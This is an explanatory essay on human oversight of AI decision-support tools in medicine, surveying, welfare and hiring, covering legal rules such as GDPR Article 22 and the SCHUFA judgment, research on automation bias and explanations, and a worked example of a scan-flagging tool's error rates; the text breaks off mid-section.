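# Human oversight of AI decision-support tools, from design to use, and accountability to the people affected

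## Decision-support tools and the people they affect

A decision-support tool is software that gives a professional a score, flag, ranking or recommendation about a case, while the professional formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to mark suspicious areas on scans, surveyors to estimate house values, welfare offices to sort claimants, and employers to rank applicants. Many of the newer tools use machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from past cases, while others apply fixed rules written by people. With both kinds, the professional signs a decision that software has partly prepared, and the decision affects someone else, who may not know the software exists. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person monitors the tool's outputs and can intervene.

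### What counts as decision support

A decision-support tool informs a person who then makes the decision, whereas an automated decision-making system makes the decision itself. Property valuation software is a decision-support tool if a surveyor looks at its figure and then signs a valuation of her own, but it is an automated system if a mortgage lender accepts the figure without involving a surveyor. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades from their schools' past results, and nobody used its output as advice in choosing a grade. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

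Passive reference works, such as a drug handbook or a database of past house sales, are not decision-support tools. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, makes this distinction in a footnote to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that only displays or prints medical information is not decision support, but software that matches a patient's record to the relevant treatment guideline can be. Such software automates the work of finding the information that applies to a patient, which a doctor using a handbook has to do herself.

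Summaries are a harder case because a summary of a long file contains no score or recommendation. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body that regulates surveyors, covers them in its standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), in force since March 2026. The standard counts an AI summary among the outputs with a "material impact" if the surveyor relies on it in writing a report. That seems right, because the surveyor is unlikely to weigh anything the summary leaves out.

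Decision support is harder to separate from automated decisions. US law exempts some clinical decision support from the rules on medical devices, but only if the software informs a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the agency oversees it as a device. The FDA generally considers a clinician unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt, although it still supports a decision in the ordinary sense, because a radiologist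 reads the scan and signs the report.

The FDA's test depends on what the maker intends, while the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, looks at what staff do with the output. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a tool to treat it as if it ran on its own. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output, or lack of output, even when other available evidence contradicts it. Following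 a correct score is not a failure, and the EDPS gives no figure for how often the Durham officers followed the score.

The word "formally" in the definition matters because it specifies who signs the decision, but not how much that person really decides. The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not separate recommending from deciding in its definition of an AI system either. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* lists both "recommendations" and "decisions" among the outputs that make software an AI system.

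### Four fields, four roles

The most familiar example is in medicine. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms while software suggested a category for each on the standard scale used in breast imaging. In property, a tool may suggest a value for a house or recommend which part of a building the surveyor should check for a fault. In welfare, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories by age, education, work history and similar data. The category determined how much support each person could get, but client advisers had the authority to change it. For hiring, the EDPS describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom saw an AI recommendation while others saw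 none.

All these settings involve the same four roles. The provider is the company or body that develops the tool and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its work. The professional user sees the output and decides the case, and the affected person is the person the decision concerns.

The first two terms come from *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, and their legal definitions are a little wider than they look. A company that commissions a system and markets it under its own trademark is a provider. A hospital that develops a tool in-house and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. A surveyor in sole practice is both deployer and professional user. The Act's preamble also acknowledges that using a system "may affect persons other than the deployer" (*Recital 13*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy).

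Real supply chains involve more parties. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers with government backing, published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement distinguishes between data providers, developers of general-purpose "foundation" models, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. A hospital may therefore deal with only one of several companies behind its imaging software.

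### Where the contracts stop

| Field | Provider | Deployer | Professional user | Affected person | Where the contracts stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Imaging-software company | Hospital | Radiologist | Patient | The company contracts with the hospital, never with the patient |
| Property | Valuation-software company | Surveying firm | Surveyor | House buyer | The firm's client is the lender; the buyer may have no contract with the firm or the company |
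| Welfare | Body that builds the profiling tool | Employment office | Client adviser | Job seeker | Legislation, rather than a contract, ties the job seeker to the office |
| Hiring | Recruitment-software company | Employer | Recruiter | Applicant | The applicant has no contract with the company and none yet with the employer |

Many contracts link the parties in the upper part of the chain. They set performance standards and warranties, cap or exclude liability, and shift tasks from one party to another. A model developer may exclude liability for what a customer does with its system and require the customer to take on testing and oversight. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the taskforce's lawyers expect such terms to remain the main way of allocating losses. The law firm gives the example of a patient who is outside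 these contracts and is harmed because a doctor relied on an AI diagnosis.

That patient faces the first gap. The software company and the hospital may have divided every foreseeable risk between them in a contract that she has never seen and normally could not enforce. In England, a National Health Service patient does not ordinarily have a contract with the hospital either. Any claim she has must come from duties that the law imposes regardless of any contract, above all the duty of care, which requires taking reasonable care not to harm someone.

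The house buyer's position is less obvious, since she may have paid for the valuation and may well rely on it. But where a lender hires a surveyor to check that a house is worth the loan, the surveyor's contract is with the lender. Under the RICS standard, firms must tell clients in writing, before using an AI system with a material impact, when and for what purpose they will use it. Their terms of engagement must also set out how a client can contest that use or seek redress. Pullinger and Rowlands list communication with "other relevant stakeholders" among the standard's aims, but the specific duties to disclose are owed to clients, and a buyer in this position is not the surveyor's client.

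### Design, deployment and use

An error that reaches the affected person has passed through three stages, and a different party controls each.

Design covers everything until the tool leaves the provider. The provider chooses the data the tool learns from, the form of its output, what the screen shows beside that output and how many clicks a professional needs to overrule it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider of a system classed as high-risk by the AI Act must identify oversight measures before the system reaches the market. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for some that form part of regulated products.

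At the deployment stage, an organisation such as a hospital or surveying firm decides whether to acquire the tool, which cases to use it for, what training to provide and how much time to allow per case. The RICS standard, for example, requires a firm to record in writing why AI is the most appropriate tool for the task before using an AI system with a material impact. The firm must keep a register of such systems and review its AI risks at least every quarter. It must also put written questions to the supplier, including how accurate and diverse the training data are and how far the supplier accepts liability. If the supplier gives incomplete answers or none, the firm must log the missing information as a risk.

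At the use stage, a professional has a case and the tool's output in front of her. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential here because someone can still stop the output before it takes effect. For surveyors, a named and appropriately qualified person must accept responsibility for using the output, and the reasons for trusting it must be recorded in writing. If a tool produces outputs in bulk, the firm may instead check random samples, which means no professional looks at most of the cases, though the firm remains accountable for every output.

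Advisers in the Polish employment offices had the formal power to change a job seeker's category, but other people's earlier decisions about the tool's design and deployment made that power much less useful. The display was designed in a way that made it hard to judge whether the category suited the person. In deployment, advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

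The provider may know little about how a customer will deploy the system, and the deployer may know little about how people will work with it, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes in describing the taskforce's statement. For example, a company can test its software thoroughly and never learn that one hospital gives its radiologists half the time the designers assumed.

### The scan example

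A hypothetical hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a disease. A software company supplies a tool that examines each scan and either flags it or doesn't. A radiologist then reads the scan and signs the report.

| | Disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No flag | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 90 of the 100 diseased scans, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, is 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy scans, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

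Both rates sound good, and a sales brochure could quote them honestly. But neither one tells the radiologist what she needs to know about the scan on her screen. She doesn't know whether it shows disease; she knows only whether it carries a flag. Of the 585 flagged scans, 90 show disease, so about 15% of flags are right and the other 85% are false alarms. The reason is that healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by 99 to 1, so that even a small error rate among them yields more flags than the disease does. In general terms, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of scans that show disease:

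share of flags that are right = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The chance that a flagged patient has the disease is 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 0.15. The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of disease from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 7.

In the formula, *p* depends on the hospital and its patients, while *s* and *f* describe the tool. Suppose a specialist clinic bought the same software, that both rates held there, and that 10% of its scans showed disease. Two thirds of its flags would be right, and about 1 in 87 of its unflagged scans would be missed cases. A provider that doesn't know where its customers will use the tool can't tell them how far to trust a flag, and a deployer that knows only the two rates in the brochure must count its own cases to work it out.

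Unflagged scans are the harder problem at the invented hospital too. Of the 9,415 unflagged scans, 10 show disease the tool missed, or about 1 in 940. Over a year, that is about one missed case every five weeks, among some 180 unflagged scans a week. Most tools of this kind compute a score and flag scans above a cut-off. The company, or the hospital if the product allows it, could lower the cut-off to catch some of the ten, but this would produce more false alarms than the present 495. These figures describe the tool alone. They don't show how many of the 100 scans with disease the radiologist would have identified without it, or how many of the ten she finds anyway.

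One of the ten patients comes to harm. The software did not flag her scan, the radiologist reported it as healthy, and the disease was found too late for the treatment that would have helped her earlier. She has no contract with the software company. Who is accountable for the error, and could a person have caught it, given how the company built the tool, how the hospital ran it and what the radiologist had in front of her that day?

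## What makes human oversight meaningful

A radiologist at the hospital in the scan example read and signed every report, including the one that missed the patient's disease, but this does not establish that she oversaw the tool. The EDPS counts oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The two definitions overlap almost entirely, and researchers commonly use the words as synonyms.

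Both definitions are based on results, which makes them hard to apply to a single case. When the radiologist agrees with a correct flag, her involvement doesn't change the result, and her signature doesn't show whether she would have caught an incorrect flag. A hospital planning how to staff its reading room needs to know what conditions allow a person to improve results.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

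Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions, all of which are needed to reliably avert a harm. She must have causal power (some action open to her would avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows that the harm is coming and which action would help), self-control (she is able to carry out that action) and fitting intentions (she wants to carry it out).

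Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the tool is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. Suppose the hospital buys a new make of scanner on which the tool misses far more disease, and nobody tells the radiologist. She is rested and conscientious, and she is free to report whatever she sees, but when the tool flags nothing, she trusts it as much as she rightly did with the old scanner. She doesn't need complete knowledge, but she does need to know enough to recognise the cases in which the tool is likely to fail. She also has to know how to act. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an employee's poor performance. He sees at once that the software has linked the warning to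 the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change the record.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Ofqual had an External Advisory Group for its grading algorithm, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it. Its members therefore lacked causal power, however much they knew and however good their motives. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Unattractive options still count, so a recruiter who must file a report every time she departs from a ranking has causal power, though the requirement may discourage her from using it.

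Self-control means that the person can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through. A radiologist at the end of a double shift may have the information and authority she needs and want to find every tumour, yet still look at the hundredth unflagged scan without taking it in. Real cases are usually harder to classify. The EDPS describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car, had been watching television on her phone. She lacked self-control if hours of uneventful driving had worn down her ability to pay attention, but if she simply preferred the show, the fault lay in her intentions. The remedies differ, since shorter shifts would help only in the first case.

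An overseer with fitting intentions aims to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. The EDPS uses Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, to illustrate oversight without such intentions. The system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, in the EDPS's account, had the theoretical power and understanding to stop them. But management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. A professional can also lack fitting intentions without being lazy or malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people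 who look weaker on paper.

Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. They equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An employer that withholds training or time therefore weakens both the oversight and the case for blaming the professional when it fails.

The four conditions are more useful for identifying what is wrong with an oversight arrangement than for deciding whether it is good enough. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". They defend this vagueness by arguing that settings differ. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

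### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Policy documents often describe a person's role by her position relative to a "loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead defines these positions by how the person causally contributes to decisions. A person is in the loop, which the paper calls a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, a corrective role, if the process produces decisions by default and she can stop, change or override them. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if a lending system pays out only after she approves, and on the loop if it pays out after an hour unless she objects.

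"In command" is a broader term. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI used it to mean the ability to oversee a system's overall activity and wider effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use the system. A hospital's board can be in command of the scan tool even if none of its members ever sees a scan.

People on the loop can set limits before the tool runs, intervene while it runs, or review its outputs later and adjust it for future cases. In the scan example, the hospital sets a limit in advance if it chooses the cut-off score for a flag. A monthly review of missed cases comes too late for patients whose reports have already gone out, but it may protect later patients.

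From these definitions Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must approve every case is part of the decision and, in that role, not its overseer. The argument has three premises:

1. To oversee a process is to monitor it from outside and to intervene when necessary.
2. A person is outside a process only if it would produce its decisions without her.
3. A process that requires a person's approval in every case produces no decision without her.

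The conclusion follows, and it holds whether she studies each case or approves everything unread.

The argument gives a less clear result for a doctor. In the invented hospital, the radiologist must sign every report before it leaves, so she is in the loop of reporting. But the tool flags scans whether or not she is there, and she can disregard a flag before it affects the patient, which puts her on the loop of flagging. Her role therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux acknowledge this with the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic. They also accept that one person can hold both roles. So the doctor can oversee the tool, but through her power to disregard its flags rather than through her signature.

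The premise that oversight must come from outside is also a proposed definition of the word, and lawmakers don't consistently follow it. For certain biometric identification systems, the AI Act's article on human oversight forbids the deployer from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, which makes those two people part of the decision process. A doctor who reads every scan carefully and catches the tool's mistakes also fits the EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight, whatever her position in the causal chain.

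Baum and Laux are more convincing when they warn that people who work inside a process lose the distance needed to judge it. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that it has reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She relies on that sense even when she overrides the system. They propose adding layers of oversight, so that someone other than the frontline professional reviews patterns across many cases. The tool in the scan example misses about one case every five weeks. Nobody reading scans one at a time would notice if that rate doubled, but someone who compared a year's reports with later diagnoses might.

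### When the law counts a human as involved

Data protection law has to distinguish real from nominal human involvement, because people's rights depend on the difference. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on explicit consent. Read literally, the article doesn't cover decision-support tools, because a professional makes the decision.

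The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected such a narrow reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and gives the scores to its business partners. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its partners made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in her protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

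The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring court, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A Dutch parliamentary paper concludes that Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision.

The judgment doesn't quantify "strongly", and the phrase doesn't distinguish a loan officer who follows scores without thinking from one who examines each file and usually agrees with the score. A radiologist who reads every image herself presumably doesn't draw strongly on the flag, but one who clears unflagged scans at a glance might. However, the case concerned credit contracts, and it is uncertain whether the judgment applies to a diagnosis.

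Article 22 has been under review since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed rewording it in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The proposal would turn the article into a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are permitted. It would also make clear that a contract can justify such a decision even where a human could have made it. A separate omnibus law, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2026, did not change Article 22.

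In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets out what a human must contribute when software selects tax returns for manual checks. The official who handles a selected case must be able to judge whether the selection was justified, so she has to know how the process works and how it shapes the final decision. The tax authority must be able to account for this where necessary, so that the taxpayer can defend herself in court. The opinion also points out that a tool that marks 1% of applications as high-risk has profiled the other 99% too and labelled them low-risk. The regulator sees no significant effect on a taxpayer whose return is not selected for a manual check, but the effect can be grave for a patient whose scan is not flagged.

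The 2025 consultation draft turns this standard into questions for organisations, such as whether the person reviewing a case can consider facts that the software lacks. For example, a warehouse system might mark an employee as underperforming because he clocked in late, while a reviewer would quickly see that he had a dentist's appointment. Other questions concern how much time reviewers have, whether they are free to overrule the software and whether they could make the decision without it. The regulator issued its final guidelines in July 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

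Organisations may struggle to prove that they meet such a standard. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reports that the data protection regulator raised three serious concerns about its selection software. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it did. In August 2025 the regulator asked for a plan to put this right (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

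UK legislation now considers whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the Data Protection Act's law-enforcement provisions as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, sets out a matching test for organisations in general. Special rules apply if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

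The consequences of failing the test have also changed. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026. Article 22 was a general prohibition with narrow exceptions, whereas the new articles are more permissive and rely on safeguards. Strict limits remain for sensitive information, including health data. Outside those limits, the main benefit to an organisation of showing meaningful involvement is that it doesn't have to provide the safeguards, such as a way to challenge the decision, so it still has a reason to exaggerate its reviewers' role.

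The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, a commentary for employers, describes the required human involvement as active and genuine. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Many employers seem to fall short of this standard. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO reviewed the use of recruitment tools with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

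### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Such findings support Ben Green's argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which Sterz and colleagues discuss at length. Green examined 41 policy documents and found that many of them restrict solely automated decisions or insist on human discretion. These rules assume that people can supervise the tools, but the evidence Green cites suggests that they often can't. People accept wrong outputs and overturn right ones, and remedies such as training or displaying the software's confidence have inconsistent effects. When oversight doesn't work, a rule that permits a risky tool on condition that someone oversees it makes the tool easier to adopt without removing the risk, and the human's presence makes a flawed tool look safe. Green wants institutions to gather evidence that people can oversee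 a tool before relying on them to do so.

The EDPS shares much of this concern and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations confidently.

One reply to Green is that people can provide effective oversight under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and to designs that combine human and machine judgement more successfully. In one design, the software proposes a set of answers that has at least a preset probability of containing the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the software decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting the person's choice this way produced more accurate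 decisions for certain tasks. The design is promising, but it is closer to a division of labour than to oversight because nobody checks the cases that the software decides alone.

Another reply is that organisations should fix poor oversight by improving whichever of the four conditions are lacking. That is fair, but someone still has to show that the conditions hold, which is Green's practical demand. The EDPS takes the compatible position that oversight should complement a well-tested tool and cannot make up for a defective one. Where someone checks what reviewers do, the legal tests also weaken the incentive that worries Green, since an organisation gains nothing in law from a reviewer who doesn't meet them. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against rules that merely require a person to be present than against rules that require proof that the person makes a difference.

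### A tool more accurate than its overseer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The overseer overturns a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *w* of its right ones. She reduces the total number of errors only if

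*h* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *h* ÷ *w* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The tool in the scan example is wrong about 505 of 10,000 scans, with 10 missed cases and 495 false alarms. For the radiologist's changes to reduce the total number of errors, she must therefore be more than about 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. A more accurate tool would require her to be more discerning. If it were wrong in only 1% of cases, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

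A radiologist who would make more mistakes than an AI tool when working alone can still improve on its results if her mistakes fall on different cases, perhaps because she has read the patient's history, which the software didn't use. If she looks at the same image and sees less in it, she will rarely help.

An error count also gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. Suppose the radiologist finds four of the ten cases that the tool missed, but wrongly recalls 47 (0.5%) of the 9,405 healthy patients it did not flag. Total errors rise by 43. The hospital may still prefer this result if it considers one missed case worse than a dozen unnecessary recalls. Whether her involvement improves decisions therefore depends partly on a value judgement.

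Suppose that her interventions do make matters worse on any reasonable weighting. Her oversight then isn't meaningful under the EDPS's definition, however hard she works. It isn't effective under Sterz and colleagues' definition either, because she can't tell the tool's mistakes from its correct answers and so lacks epistemic access. The sensible response would be to follow the tool in nearly every case. Her decisions would improve, but she would then draw strongly on its output, and a court that extended the SCHUFA reasoning to her work could treat that output as the decision. Such a ruling would be defensible, because Article 22 also protects people's ability to contest a decision, and even a very accurate tool gets some cases wrong.

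Bainbridge thought that the operator in this position could judge only at a more general level whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. For the scan tool, that would mean comparing reports with later diagnoses and checking whether a new scanner or a different group of patients had made the tool less reliable. These checks would not have helped the patient on the day of her scan, because only a radiologist who noticed something the software had missed could have caught the disease then.

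## Building oversight into the tool

Before the hospital bought the software, the provider had decided much of what that radiologist could notice. It had chosen which scans the tool was for, what score would trigger a flag, what would appear on the screen and when, and what the system would record. The hospital can change these settings only where the product allows it.

### Purpose and limits

Suppose the company in the scan example developed and tested its software on images from one make of scanner. If the instructions name that make, the hospital knows to check the software again when it switches to another. But the radiologist has no reason to trust the tool less after the switch if the instructions describe it only as "detection software for hospital imaging".

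The AI Act defines a tool's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, as shown in sales material and public statements as well as the manual. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot exclude a use in its terms of service while promoting it in its marketing. If the company's brochure promised that radiologists could clear unflagged scans in seconds, that promise would presumably help define the tool's intended purpose, even if the manual recommended careful reading.

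If a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the product's purpose unless the provider has consistently ruled them out. A deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes the tool high-risk.

### Where to set the alarm

Suppose that lowering the cut-off for flagging scans would raise the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%, while raising the cut-off would reduce sensitivity to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. For the hospital's 10,000 scans, the errors would be as follows.

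| Cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors | Share of flags that are right | Disease among unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5 | 1,188 | 1,193 | 7% | about 1 in 1,740 |
| Present | 10 | 495 | 505 | 15% | about 1 in 940 |
| Higher | 20 | 198 | 218 | 29% | about 1 in 490 |

The higher cut-off produces the fewest errors of the three. But a tool that never flagged anything would do better still, with only 100 errors, all of them missed cases. Someone therefore has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Let *M* be the harm of one missed case and *F* the harm of one false alarm. If a lower cut-off raises sensitivity by Δ*s* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*, and a share *p* of scans shows disease, the change is worthwhile only if

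*M* ÷ *F* > (Δ*f* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ (Δ*s* × *p*)

At the hospital, the right-hand side is 0.07 × 0.99 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01), or about 139, so the tool raises about 139 extra false alarms for each extra case it finds. At the specialist clinic, where 10% of scans show disease, the same change adds only about 13 per extra case. A provider that sets one cut-off for every customer makes this value judgement for all of them, probably without knowing their patients.

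The arithmetic also leaves out how the radiologist would react. With the lower cut-off, she would see about 25 flags a week, 23 of them false. If she learned to dismiss the flags, she might also dismiss the five additional cases, and the patients would gain nothing.

With two cut-offs, the tool could also abstain. It would flag the 278 scans above the higher cut-off, clear the 8,717 below the lower one and mark the 1,005 in between as undecided. About 1 in 67 of the undecided scans would show disease. The tool's error rate on the scans it did classify would fall from about 5% to 2.3%, and the radiologist would know which 19 or so scans a week needed her unaided judgement. But the tool would still clear five diseased scans. Abstaining on middling scores also won't catch every unfamiliar image, because software can give a confident score to an image unlike any it has learned from.

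The provider can display the tool's uncertainty, for example as a probability of disease, instead of a bare flag. This figure is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 15% of the scans labelled "15%" show disease. Calibration depends on the patients, so a figure that is right at the hospital would be far too low at the clinic. Even a calibrated figure may not improve decisions, because a warning that the tool is uncertain helps only people who can do better than the tool on those cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the tool's reliability but did not, on their own, make their decisions more accurate.

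### Explanations

Many providers add an explanation to the output, such as a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the score. They hope that a professional will notice when the reasons are bad and reject the conclusion.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if a heat map came with it. The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from a model deliberately biased to rely on features that should not have decided the diagnosis. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small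 enough to be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have revealed the bias, but they did not reliably keep the clinicians from being misled.

An experiment with easier tasks had a similar result. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and the system did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

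Some explanations are still useful. If an explanation points to a particular line in a patient's file, the doctor can read that line and check whether it supports the conclusion. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the software found its evidence, but the doctor must still work out what the evidence is. Neither kind of explanation is likely to have helped the patient in the scan example, because the tool did not flag her scan, and software that explains only its flags gives no explanation for the scans it doesn't flag.

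### Advice before or after judgement

An interface can instead make the professional think before she sees the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such features "cognitive forcing functions" and tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal with a better one. Some could see the AI's suggestion only by asking for it, some had to choose an answer first, and some had to wait before the suggestion appeared. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when a suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, which gives companies that depend on user satisfaction a reason to avoid them. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs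 may help least with the staff who need the most prompting to think.

Professionals react similarly, with mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the tool's output agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the tool. The extra step did not slow them down.

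Judging first protects a professional from bad advice but also makes her resist good advice. Nineteen vets are too few to show which effect is larger, and the answer will differ from tool to tool. The case for reading first is strong for unflagged scans, however. A radiologist who has already examined the image can't have skipped it because the tool didn't flag it, and she can still take another look if the tool does flag something.

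### What overseers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied interfaces from the user's perspective. They held four workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work, half computer scientists and half psychologists. An AI system had marked 82 answers, and each group had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, the groups built paper mock-ups of the interface they would have liked.

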